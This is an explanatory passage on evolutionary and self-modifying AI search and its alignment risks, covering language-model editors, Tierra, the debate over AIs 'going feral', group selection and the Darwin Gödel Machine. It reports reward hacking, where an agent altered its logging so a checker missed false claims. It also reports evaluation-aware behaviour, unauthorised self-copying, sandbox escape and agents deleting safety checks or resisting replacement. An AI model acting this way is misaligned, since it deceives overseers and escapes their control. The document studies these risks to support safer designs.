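Here *w* is the parent's weights, *X*ᵢ is one of *I* recorded situations and *k* runs over the network's outputs. One version of the method picks a random direction for the mutation and adjusts the mutation's size until the divergence reaches a chosen level. Another uses gradients to estimate how sensitive the outputs are to each weight, then divides the noise on that weight by its sensitivity. Suppose two weights have sensitivities of 10 and 0.1. Noise of 0.05 on each would shift the output by 0.5 and 0.005 respectively. Dividing by sensitivity changes the noise to 0.005 and 0.5, so each weight shifts the output by 0.05.

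These gradients describe how the network's outputs respond to its weights. They contain no information about reward, so selection still determines which offspring survive. In a maze task with networks of 32 to 101 layers and up to about a million weights, one of the gradient versions evolved successful navigators significantly more often than ordinary mutation did.

"Safe" here means only that offspring behave much like their parent, so the offspring of a trampler will probably trample too. If the parent already behaves well, the method should help preserve its habits. It would also suit selective discovery, because fewer offspring would jump to distant cells.

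But if the records do not test a habit that matters for the agent's goals, the formula could erase that habit faster than ordinary mutation would. For example, if the recorded situations contain no marked squares, the weights that make the agent avoid them may appear to have almost no effect on the output. Dividing by a sensitivity near zero then gives those weights the largest changes. The designer can prevent this by adding situations with marked squares, and with cheese away from the corner, to every parent's records before calculating the sensitivities.

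### Language models that propose edits

When the candidates are programs, random changes are even more destructive, because most break the code. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) replaced random changes with edits from a language model. This 300-million-parameter model had been trained by gradient descent on changes that programmers made to real code, paired with the short messages they wrote to describe each change. During the search, the model receives a parent program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function", and writes a matching edit.

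One comparison of mutation operators used a short program with up to five bugs and measured how often a single mutation fixed them all. With five bugs, random mutation failed in all 100,000 attempts, while the language model sometimes succeeded. The model could make several related changes at once, such as correcting every misnamed variable in a line.

In the main experiment, the candidates were Python programs that describe two-dimensional walking robots made of masses and springs. MAP-Elites sorted the robots by height, width and mass into 1,728 cells (12 × 12 × 12) and kept the robot that travelled furthest in each cell. Each run began with one simple handwritten program and tested about a million edits. Most of the starting programs led to nearly full grids, although the model's original training data contained no such robots. Lehman and colleagues then trained the model further on edits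 that the search had accepted, which greatly improved its performance.

An alternative is to put several parents into a language model's prompt and let the model continue the pattern. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) tests this method on the same walking robots, and the experiments with stories also used it.

Through such an operator, alignment by gradient descent can again influence the search. The language model has learned human concepts, and it has often also learned to follow instructions and avoid certain kinds of harm. If the maze agents were programs, the designer could ask the model for an edit that makes an agent find the cheese wherever it is and go around marked squares, which isn't possible when random noise produces the edits.

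It is uncertain how much an editing model's own dispositions affect the goals of the candidates it edits. The experiments above measured repaired bugs, distance walked and the quality of texts, so they don't test this. The effect probably depends on the kind of candidate. A sorting program has no goals to influence. A maze program might reflect how the model interprets the task's purpose, and the influence would be more direct for an agent that calls a language model while it runs.

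### How far to rely on the editing model

The best reason to rely on the editing model is that a round of selection conveys only a few bits of information, while an instruction to a language model can draw on everything the model learned about cheese, mazes and rules. Sheth and colleagues say that language models now guide so many open-ended searches because they have this implicit understanding of human preferences.

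The model can also help when two goals score equally well on the criterion. Suppose its edits turn 10% of the corner-runners' offspring into cheese-seekers and 1% of the cheese-seekers' offspring into corner-runners. The population then settles at 10/11, or 91%, cheese-seekers. In the earlier example, biased random mutation would gradually have eliminated the cheese-seekers.

However, this influence works only while selection is neutral or weak. Suppose a program that cuts across marked squares leaves *a* times as many offspring as a careful one, and the model repairs a share *r* of those offspring as it edits them. While such programs are rare, their share of the population is multiplied in each generation by

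*a*(1 − *r*)

If *a* is 1.25, the model has to repair more than 20% of the offspring to stop the bad programs from spreading. If an exploit raises *a* to 10, it has to repair more than 90%. Even if the model produces such an exploit only once in 10,000 edits, selection can spread it from that one program. A model that edits well therefore can't make up for a selection criterion that strongly rewards breaking the rule.

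The ability to make coordinated changes makes language models useful, but it also makes them more likely to find exploits. An exploit may require five changes, none of which raises the score alone. Random mutation would almost never find all five, but a language model could write them in a single edit, just as one repaired five bugs at once.

Using one language model to write every edit can also introduce the same mistake into every lineage, such as the false assumption that the cheese is always in the corner. Random mutations introduce different mistakes in different lineages, so some lineages usually escape any particular one. An archive won't necessarily preserve an alternative to a shared mistake, especially if the same model also judges diversity and doesn't detect the difference. Using models from different developers for editing and judging should help, although models trained on similar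 text may still share many faults.

Training the editor on accepted edits adds another risk, because the acceptance criterion then shapes the editor as well as the population. If some accepted edits exploit a flaw, the editor may learn to produce more of them, including in lineages that never contained the exploit. Lehman and colleagues carried out only one round of such training and measured its effect on the robots' performance. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting one language-model agent rewrite both its own instructions and those of the agent that edits the candidates. Sheth and colleagues warn that, in a system that keeps changing, evidence of alignment at one time may not hold for what the system produces later. Tests of the original editor would therefore have to be repeated each time it is retrained or its instructions are rewritten.

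A designer can run such a test without selection. The editor makes several thousand edits to a known cheese-seeker and a known corner-runner, and the designer counts how many offspring change goals in each direction. These counts directly estimate the editor's bias and the repair rate *r*. The test is much less informative about rare exploits, because a full search makes far more edits.

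## Keeping control of reproduction

In the searches described so far, the designer's program decides which candidates leave offspring. The designer loses that control if candidates can copy themselves. Suppose the maze program gives careful agents 1.2 offspring on average and agents that trample marked squares 0.8. If an agent that tramples squares finds a way to copy itself once without permission, it leaves 1.8 offspring on average and spreads, although its score is as bad as before. The designer's score then matters only to the extent that it affects how many copies an agent leaves.

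### Programs that copy themselves

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the biologist Thomas Ray (1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. Ray put in one handwritten program of 80 instructions that did nothing but copy itself. Each program had its own simulated processor, and a "slicer" gave the processors short turns. When memory was about 80% full, a "reaper" began deleting programs, mostly the older ones, though programs that produced errors were deleted sooner. Variation came mainly from random bit flips, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. There was no score or gradient training, and a program did well by copying itself quickly and avoiding the reaper.

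Parasites typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions. A program could write only to its own memory, but it could run code in a neighbour's. The ancestor used short patterns to find its parts, and one flipped bit could turn the marker for its copying routine into the marker for its end. A program with this mutation measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, leaving out the copying routine. Its offspring could not reproduce alone, but they could run the copying routine of an ordinary program nearby. These parasites had less to copy, so they outcompeted their hosts until hosts became scarce. Then the parasites died back, the hosts recovered, and the cycle repeated.

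Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the parasites, but a parasite of 51 instructions got round it. Other programs, which Ray calls hyper-parasites, captured the processor of any parasite that ran their code and used it to copy themselves instead. They drove the parasites extinct, which left a population of close relatives. Programs of 61 instructions then evolved that could reproduce only beside others like themselves, because neighbours passed control of the processor to one another. Finally, cheats of 27 instructions settled between these neighbours and captured the processor as control passed between them.

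Ray specified none of these outcomes, but the rules of the world still favoured some programs over others. When all turns were the same length, short programs had an advantage and parasites flourished. When Ray gave longer programs more than their proportional share of time, programs in one run grew beyond 23,000 instructions. The rules about death matter too. *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* describes grids of self-copying cells with no objective. In one long run, a budget made cells die on schedule, and new agents kept appearing. In another, without a budget, the grid filled up and few new agents formed.

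In Avida, a later system in the same tradition, programs copy themselves, usually each in its own memory, and researchers can reward tasks such as simple logical operations with extra processor time. The extra time helps a program only if it lets the program copy itself faster. If a task doubles a program's processor time but triples the number of steps it needs to reproduce, programs that skip the task leave more copies. Researchers cannot always rely on tests to see what such programs do, since one Avida population evolved to behave differently when tested.

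The maze agents would be in a similar position if they could use cheese to copy themselves. Without a designer's score, an intended goal can survive only while it helps the agents that have it to reproduce. Selection would still favour finding cheese, because agents would need it to make copies, but it would favour going round marked squares only if crossing them reduced the number of copies.

### Breeders and ecosystems

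In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels apply these lessons to current AI. They distinguish a *breeder scenario*, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an *ecosystem scenario*, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish copying in an ecosystem reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even among very simple systems. Harm doesn't require high intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects.

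A system moves from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario as it meets three conditions: it can make working copies without a person's approval, the copies inherit changes, and something other than the breeder's criterion decides which copies last. Müller and colleagues see current research moving this way through self-improving learning rules, agents that reward or deploy themselves, and AI that writes code for software and robots. These developments alone don't complete the move. For example, a coding agent that rewrites itself is still in the breeder scenario if a fixed program tests every version and decides which ones continue.

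Müller and colleagues propose that people control when an AI system may replicate, treat variants of a model as genetic material, and change selection pressures so that deception and escape bring no advantage. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, human control of reproduction must be central and complete, because imperfect control selects for systems that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

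This can happen quickly. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of a program are running, and 100 of them carry a change that makes them harder to find. A sweep deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the resistant ones, leaving about 10,000 ordinary copies and 50 resistant ones, so the resistant share rises from 0.01% to 0.5%. If the survivors all multiply at the same rate until there are a million again, a second sweep raises the share to 20% and a third to 93%. The same sweep works much better early on, when there might be only ten copies, all ordinary, and it would have a 90% chance of deleting every one.

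Müller and colleagues also see a danger in breeding itself. Farmers selected cattle for milk and beet for sugar, which don't help an organism escape, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may make it harder to control. In Lande's equation, this loss of controllability would be a correlated response, and its size would depend on the covariance between ability and controllability. Nobody has measured that covariance for AI systems, and it could differ between kinds of search. For example, better programming skill may help an agent escape if it can reach its own evaluator, while better navigation doesn't help a maze agent escape.

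### The argument that selection favours selfish AI

An earlier argument holds that competition between companies and countries may be enough, without AI systems that copy themselves. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, rests it on two premises:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
2. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

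Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish and have no motivation to cooperate with people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines "selfish" broadly to cover traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs would count as selfish, even if it had no concern for itself.

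Hendrycks supports the first premise with three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. The members of a population must vary, they must differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. AI systems meet these conditions because there are many of them, some succeed more than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. Competition then weakens deliberate control. Companies hand more decisions to AI because it is cheaper, and they drop checks that have found no errors for months.

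Hendrycks supports the second premise by comparing an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The less constrained agent has more options, so it does better whenever it would benefit from breaking the law undetected. Hendrycks also argues that the mechanisms that support altruism among humans, such as kinship and reciprocity, may fail between humans and AIs. On this view, it isn't enough for some developers to build altruistic AIs, because less altruistic AIs will outcompete theirs.

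Having more options is an advantage only if the gains from breaches exceed the penalties. Suppose the less constrained agents win 5% more business in each generation, but customers and regulators withdraw a share *q* of them after discovering breaches. Relative to the strict agents, their numbers change by a factor of 1.05(1 − *q*) per generation, so they decline if *q* is above about 4.8%. The second premise therefore depends on how often people detect misconduct and act on it. Hendrycks's case is stronger if agents get better at hiding breaches, or if companies keep using agents after discovering them.

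In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that the argument relies on two meanings of "natural selection". They point out that Lewontin's conditions do not specify who or what does the selecting, so the conditions cover dog breeding as well as life in the wild. Only blind selection, in which nobody chooses the traits, is expected to produce selfishness. AI development looks more like domestication, which biologists usually define by human control of reproduction. Breeders have selected many dogs for low aggression and obedience, and the farm foxes became tame because experimenters chose every parent. An animal population that regains control of its own reproduction has "gone feral".

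Boudry and Friederich also dispute that market competition must erode safety. Aviation and nuclear power became safer while companies competed, helped by regulation, liability and, in aviation, passengers' preference for safe airlines. They acknowledge that AI has a wider range of uses than these technologies and that its designers understand less of how it works. The second difference seems especially important, because customers can reward safety only if they can tell which product is safer. That may be harder with AI agents than with airlines, because plane crashes are public but a user may never learn that an agent misled them.

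Their answer to the problem of deception is less convincing. They argue that deception cannot explain where selfishness came from, because an agent that hides selfish motives from its breeders must already have them. But selection can produce misleading behaviour without any motive to hide. For example, a mutation might make a maze agent avoid marked squares only in mazes like those the designer uses for evaluation, and selecting agents by their evaluation score would not remove that habit.

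Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that compete and reproduce without human control. They also warn that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed it for lethality while controlling every copy. They disagree with Hendrycks mainly about whether competition among developers is more like natural selection or selective breeding.

### The exchange of 2026

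Müller and colleagues found the comparison with domestication too reassuring, mainly because developers select AI for cognitive ability. Boudry replied in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), in a longer essay, and in a commentary in PNAS. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes the further objection that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. A company may select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement or evading filters, and attackers for offensive ability.

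Boudry answers that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners shaped crops and breeds without a central plan, and their different preferences produced variety instead of one selfish type. If a company selects an AI for being addictive, the harm comes from the company's wish for profit, as it does with cigarettes. Boudry also notes that chess programs selected for ability have become no harder to control, even though they far surpass human players.

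This distinction helps assign blame, but it is less useful for predicting goals. Suppose a platform keeps whichever agents hold users' attention longest, and some of them do so by making users anxious. The platform selected for attention and may never have considered anxiety, just as the maze designer selected for finding cheese and got agents that run to the corner. Even when many people do the selecting, there may be no one who can withdraw a harmful variant. Chess programs are also a weak precedent, because selection for winning games gives no advantage to a program that can copy itself or mislead its developers.

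In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even under full human control. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour instead of their inner workings, and such tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always worked this way. For thousands of years they chose dogs by outward traits without knowing any genetics. Boudry accepts that this carries some risk.

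The risk is greater for software because it can be copied on a much larger scale. A breeder who misjudges a dog has one dangerous dog and perhaps a litter, and can stop breeding from it once it bites someone. But suppose a model fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses on average. It has about a 90% chance of passing 10,000 trials without a failure. If people then use exact copies of it ten million times, they should expect about 100 catastrophic failures.

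The two sides also disagree about how close the ecosystem scenario is. Müller and colleagues cite work in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and work in which they did so without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. A commenter on Boudry's essay pointed to an incident in which agents driven by OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. These cases weaken the claim that AI has always been under control, but they do not amount to an ecosystem, which would require copies that keep reproducing, pass on differences and compete over many generations.

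If an ecosystem did arise, Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning permanently. Malware is an imperfect guide because, as Boudry and Friederich note, most computer viruses reproduce without any source of mutations. The evidence from domestic animals is mixed. Domestication can leave them poorly suited to life in the wild, as *Getting Back to Nature* notes, but some populations establish themselves there anyway. Tendencies bred into an AI might restrain it at first if it escaped, but selection would then preserve only those compatible with further copying.

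Despite these disagreements, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. A week after the reply, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, pointed out that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until they can measure it. They propose assessing five properties of the whole system, not just the model:

- whether it can create new instances on its own
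- whether changes to prompts, memories, tools, code or policies persist and pass on
- how it produces variation, for example by rewriting or merging parts
- what selects among the variants, such as benchmarks, engagement or evasion
- what it can reach, such as browsers, cloud resources or robots

Rana and Singh would also require developers to keep lineage records and meet conditions before release. For example, systems must not acquire cloud computing on their own or deploy themselves without supervision, variants must be signed and developers must be able to revoke them, and shutdown tests must be agreed in advance. These conditions are easier to check than whether a system is "evolvable", but they don't specify how much copying or inheritance is too much.

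### Selecting individuals or groups

A designer who controls which agents are copied can still breed harmful ones by scoring agents individually when they share an environment. Suppose five agents search the same maze and each normally collects 10 pieces of cheese. An agent that pushes the others aside gains 2 pieces, but each of the other four loses 1. Within any group, an agent that pushes collects 3 more pieces than one that doesn't, so selection on individual scores favours pushing. But if all five push, each collects only 8.

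Animal breeders have a formula for this. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, define an individual's total breeding value in groups of *n* as

TBV = A_D + (*n* − 1)A_S

A_D is the inherited effect on its own performance and A_S the inherited effect on each group mate. For barging, the total is 2 + 4 × (−1) = −2. Ordinary selection among unrelated group mates changes average performance in proportion to

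Var(A_D) + (*n* − 1) Cov(A_D, A_S)

If individuals that do well tend to harm their neighbours, the covariance is negative. If the group is large enough or the covariance is strong enough, the whole expression is negative too, and choosing the best performers makes the population perform worse.

The Price equation shows how grouping changes the outcome. If copying is exact and all groups are the same size, it becomes

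w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov_within(*w*, *z*)]

Here *z* is 1 for a barger and 0 otherwise, *w* is an agent's number of offspring, and Z and W are the group averages of *z* and *w*. The first term measures selection between groups and the second measures selection within them. Suppose half the agents barge and each agent's number of offspring is proportional to its cheese. In random groups of five, the terms are −0.1 and +0.6. Dividing their sum by the average of 9 pieces gives 0.056, so bargers rise from 50% to 55.6% of the population.

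| Who shares a maze | What determines an agent's offspring | Bargers in the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| Five random agents | Its own cheese | 55.6% |
| Five random agents | The group's average | 48.9% |
| Five copies of one agent | Its own cheese | 44.4% |

Rewarding the group's average removes the advantage of barging, but progress is slow because random groups differ little. Groups of copies differ much more, and a barger in such a group is harmed because its copies barge too.

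The geneticist William Muir tested group selection on laying hens, which sometimes peck their cage mates to death. According to Ellen and colleagues, who include Muir, he housed each sire's family together in nine-bird cages and kept or rejected whole families based on the group's survival and egg production. Mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, similar to that of unselected hens kept one to a cage. Changes in conditions may explain part of the fall, since Ellen and colleagues found in a later experiment that deaths from pecking depend strongly on factors such as light and crowding. But in the seventh generation, the selected hens also had significantly better plumage than a control line and a commercial line, all kept in multi-bird cages.

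Group selection doesn't always outperform individual selection. Ellen and colleagues calculated how one generation of equally strong selection would change hens' survival time in cages of unrelated birds. For crossbred hens, selecting individuals would shorten survival by 8.1 days, while selecting groups would lengthen it by 10.5. For purebred hens, whose effects on their own survival and on their cage mates' survival were positively correlated, the gains were almost the same, at 9.7 and 9.6 days. A designer should therefore measure how agents affect one another before giving up individual scores.

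Changing who lives together can help even when breeders still select individuals. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* describes an experiment with Japanese quail in cages of 16. Breeders used the same procedure to select two lines for weight at 43 days, but housed one line in half-sibling families and the other in random groups. Ellen and colleagues report that weight rose by 1.30 grams per "mini generation" (a fifth of a full generation) in family groups and 0.13 grams in random ones. Mortality was 6.6% in family groups and 8.5% in random ones.

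Tierra provides an uncontrolled digital comparison. Programs that depended on cooperative neighbours evolved after the hyper-parasites had left a population of close relatives. Cheats then invaded, showing how fragile such cooperation is when outsiders can enter. For this reason, *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups* lists demanding conditions for group selection: groups should be small and closely related, they should seldom exchange members, and no survivor of a failed group should join another. Many biologists consider this combination rare in nature, but a search program can impose it by running each maze with copies of one agent and deleting failed groups entirely. The agent-based model in *Evolution and the ultimatum game* uses a single number to set the chance that offspring leave their parents' group.

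Agents that show restraint within their group may not extend it to anyone outside. Five cooperating agents might collect more cheese by trampling marked squares together, and selecting groups by how much cheese they collect would reward this. The group's score therefore has to include a penalty for trampled squares. Agents that have only met copies of themselves may also treat strangers badly, so the designer should test them in mixed groups.

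### Judging who controls a system

A designer can check who controls copying, inheritance and selection in five steps, which build on the properties that Rana and Singh list.

1. List everything that one candidate can pass to another. This includes memories, prompts and tools as well as weights. If maze agents can leave notes for later agents, the notes have a lineage of their own, even if the designer controls every copy of the networks.
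2. Find out what can start each kind of copying. Look for any route that works without a person or a program outside the candidates' control, and try those routes in a sealed environment with no access to real accounts.
3. Measure how far unauthorised copying could go. Let R be the average number of further copies that each unauthorised copy makes before someone removes it.
4. Compare the number of descendants with the scores. If the lineage records show that candidates with equal scores consistently leave different numbers of descendants, something other than the written criterion is selecting. The records should also show what those candidates have in common.
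5. Check what persists without being copied. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* shows in simulations that selection can change a population whose members never reproduce.

R gives the kind of threshold that Rana and Singh ask for. If R stays below 1, an escaped program leads to R/(1 − R) further copies on average, which is 1 copy for R = 0.5, 9 for R = 0.9 and 99 for R = 0.99. If R is above 1, the copies can multiply until they run out of computers or someone intervenes. A value just below 1 is also unsafe, because every extra copy is another chance for a mutation that raises R above 1. The designer should aim for a value near zero and stop the run at the first unauthorised copy.

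Persistence can matter even when R is zero. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that cannot copy themselves, and 100 of them make themselves hard to replace, perhaps by keeping records that only they can read. Each month, staff retire 20% of the ordinary agents but only 5% of the hard-to-replace ones. After a year, about 116 agents remain, and 47% of them are hard to replace, although nobody selected for that trait. Retiring agents on a fixed schedule, regardless of how useful they seem, would remove the advantage.

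## Searching over algorithms and over agents that rewrite their own code

The searches in the earlier sections mostly produced agents, but a search can also produce algorithms, including both algorithms that train agents and agents that change their own programs. The designer has to check different things depending on which of these the search produces.

| Product of the search | Example in the maze | What alignment requires |
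|---|---|---|
| A plain algorithm | A routine that computes the shortest route | Correct answers and no side effects |
| A learning rule | A formula for adjusting agents' weights after each reward | Agents trained with it come to pursue the intended goal |
| An agent that edits itself | A maze program that rewrites its own code between runs | Its good habits, and the checks on it, survive the edits |

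A route finder has no goal, so the designer can test its answers against known shortest routes and watch for side effects. Side effects matter even in programs without goals, as the GenProg candidate that deleted the files of correct answers shows. A learning rule has no goal either, but it affects the goals of every agent that learns by it. An agent that edits itself may have a goal, and any edit could change that goal.

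### From random edits to coding agents

AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, searched for learning algorithms almost from scratch. Each candidate was a short program with one part that set up its variables, one that made predictions and one that learned from the results. Mutation randomly inserted, removed or altered basic mathematical operations, and selection favoured programs that did well on small image-classification tasks. The search started from empty programs and rediscovered simple neural networks, including the gradient descent procedure that trains their weights.

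Google DeepMind's FunSearch replaced the random edits with edits from a language model and evolved one function at a time inside a program that people had written. AlphaEvolve (2025) can change larger programs with several parts. It also alternates variation and selection, with language models proposing the changes. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies it to computing on encrypted data, a person first supplies the instructions, an example program and an evaluator, and only the best correct programs enter the database from which the system draws parents. The system can preserve variety by using MAP-Elites or "islands", populations that evolve largely separately.

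*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that the language models' weights do not change during the search. The project used OpenEvolve, an open-source system inspired by AlphaEvolve, to look for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without a forbidden pattern. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) groups OpenEvolve and AlphaEvolve with GeoEvolve, which looks up geographical knowledge in each round.

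In all of these systems, designers convey their intentions to the search mainly through the evaluator. Users often have to rephrase the problem first, because a direct request often does not suit the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* gives the example of asking AlphaEvolve for a better lower bound on how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 24 dimensions. Each time users rephrase the problem, the version that is scored may move further from the one they intended.

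By late 2026, a major difference between systems was how much of the search loop they left to a coding agent, a language model that can read files, run commands and work through many steps. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide the loop into directing the search, proposing the next candidate and judging it. Their system, EvoTrias, lets a coding agent propose candidates freely but not direct the search or judge the candidates. They used it on part of OR-Tools, Google's optimization software, which has about 680,000 lines of code. After 50 rounds, the modified solver scored 13.2% above the original on 300 problems. The same coding agent gained 4.6% when it refined its own work for 50 rounds without EvoTrias.

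### When the product is a learning rule

DiscoRL, which Junhyuk Oh and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a reinforcement learning rule that no person wrote. A neural network, the meta-network, takes an agent's predictions, actions and rewards as input and outputs targets towards which the agent's own network is updated. The researchers trained the meta-network by gradient descent, rather than by mutation and selection, on the experience of many agents in many environments. DiscoRL outperformed existing rules on a standard set of Atari games, and it beat several leading algorithms on benchmarks that were not used to discover it.

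These results measure how well the agents perform. They don't test whether a discovered rule makes agents pursue the wrong thing even when their rewards are correct, which could happen. Suppose a rule for the maze agents gives penalties only 30% of the weight it gives other rewards, perhaps because penalties were mostly noise in the environments used to discover it. Suppose also that crossing a marked square saves enough time to collect an extra half a piece of cheese on average. Under the designer's score, crossing is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 points. The rule in effect trains the agent on 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2, so the agent learns to cross.

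Every agent trained with this rule would tend to make the same mistake in any maze with the same trade-off. The search that found the rule would probably have missed the flaw. If only one discovery environment in 100 contained such a trade-off, the flaw would have lowered the rule's average score by 0.005 points. Correcting the rule later would help only agents trained afterwards, so the designer would have to retrain the others.

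Training ten agents from different random weights would not show whether the new learning rule or the mazes caused the fault, since all ten would trample marked squares in either case. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about successive versions of AI systems in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*: if several descendants fail in the same way, they may have inherited the fault or may share some other cause. The maze designer can test whether the rule is responsible by training identical networks in identical mazes with an established rule such as PPO. A consistent difference in behaviour then comes from the new rule, but the comparison can't detect a flaw that both rules share.

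Some searches write the code for training as well as the code for acting. Yu and colleagues' system, whose self-rewriting editor was described earlier, evolves optimizers steered by a small neural network. The search edits each optimizer's program, including the code that trains the network. To save computing time, each candidate's network gets only 5 rounds of training before scoring, while the final winner's gets 20. Selection therefore favours training procedures that perform well early in training. If a procedure's faults appear only after long training, its descendants can fill the archive before anyone notices the faults.

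### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO could rewrite its own problem-solving heuristics, but it depended on its user to judge the results and prune the unproductive ones, as Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible for realistic AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

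The candidates in their system (DGM) are coding agents. Each is Python code wrapped around a language model that was already trained by gradient descent and stays frozen during the search. The code contains the agent's prompts, tools and workflow. The search starts from one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files, and repeats four steps.

1. Choose a parent from the archive. An agent's chance rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but it never reaches zero.
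2. Let the parent modify itself. It analyses the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes that feature into its own code, which makes a new agent.
3. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks, then on more if it does well.
4. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

The agents cannot change the archive's rules or the way the program chooses parents. In a simplified formula for that choice, an agent's weight is its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.1, while one that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.3 and is three times as likely to be the next parent.

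After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks in the main experiment, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. These figures reflect the language models of the time, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Luck may account for part of the SWE-bench gain, because selection used many of the same tasks. But the best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which played no part in its selection. The changes the search found included more precise ways to edit files and a step that makes several attempts and picks the best.

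Two comparisons show that self-modification and the archive both mattered. Progress soon tapered off when the first agent wrote all the modifications. When each agent could descend only from the latest working version, one bad change held back every agent after it. The archive avoided this, and the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored worse than their own parents.

An archive that admits weak agents can also admit agents with bad habits. An agent only needs to run and be able to edit code to enter, and after that it can always become a parent. A designer who cares about more than coding has to add entry conditions, such as never deleting a user's files.

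Because the language model is frozen, any goals or scruples it has come from its gradient-based training. The search changes the instructions, tools and checks around the model, which can be enough to change what the whole agent does. For example, if a maze-solving program reminds its model before every move to avoid marked squares, an edit that removes the reminder to save time could lead the agent to enter them.

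### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also used the DGM to correct a fault. When its input grew very long, the language model sometimes produced false claims that it had used a tool, such as a report that tests had passed when it had not run any. The researchers scored each agent from 0 to 2 for avoiding such claims on three programming tasks, and ran the search for 150 rounds.

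One descendant reached 1.67 by detecting false claims better and removing them from the output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications without solving the problem. It changed how the agent recorded its tool use, against instructions, so that the checking program could no longer detect a false claim. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents while they modified themselves, and found that this hacking was more common when the code was visible.

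If parents are chosen in proportion to score and both agents already have the same number of children, the agent with the false 2.0 would produce about 20% more offspring than the honest agent with 1.67. The hack would then spread as a real solution would, because it scores higher. This single run doesn't show how often such hacks occur, but it does show that hiding the checking code is not enough when the checker relies on records written by the agent's own code.

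### Making the improvement procedure editable

The DGM depends on the assumption that an agent that scores better on the benchmark is also better at modifying itself. This is plausible when the benchmark tests programming, because self-modification is also a programming task. It fails for an agent that reviews scientific papers, because being good at reviewing doesn't help it rewrite Python. The DGM also uses a fixed, handwritten procedure to decide what an agent should change next.

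*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. A hyperagent is one program that contains a task agent, which performs the tasks, and a meta agent, which modifies the program. The meta agent can also rewrite itself, so later generations may look for improvements differently. The language model stays frozen, and in the main experiments the rules for choosing parents and evaluating agents stay fixed.

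The researchers ran the search on two tasks together, predicting whether a paper was accepted at a conference and designing rewards for a simulated robot. Over five runs, the best hyperagents' median test score rose from 0 to 0.710 on the paper task and from 0.060 to 0.372 on the robot task. The 0 on the paper task exaggerates the improvement, because the first agent could not produce answers in the required format. The original DGM scored 0 on both tasks. A version adapted by hand to these tasks scored 0.590 and 0.348, which was not significantly different statistically from the hyperagents' results.

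The improvement procedure also worked in a new field. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents from these runs and had them produce agents that grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The score rose by 0.630 over 50 rounds with the meta agent held fixed. Transferring only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. The evolved meta agents had developed generally useful methods, such as keeping notes on earlier attempts and tracking which changes had helped.

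Bad habits could transfer in the same way. If a meta agent learned to delete slow safety checks on one task because they lowered its score, it might also delete them on the next task. The transfer experiments measured only performance, so they do not show how often this happens.

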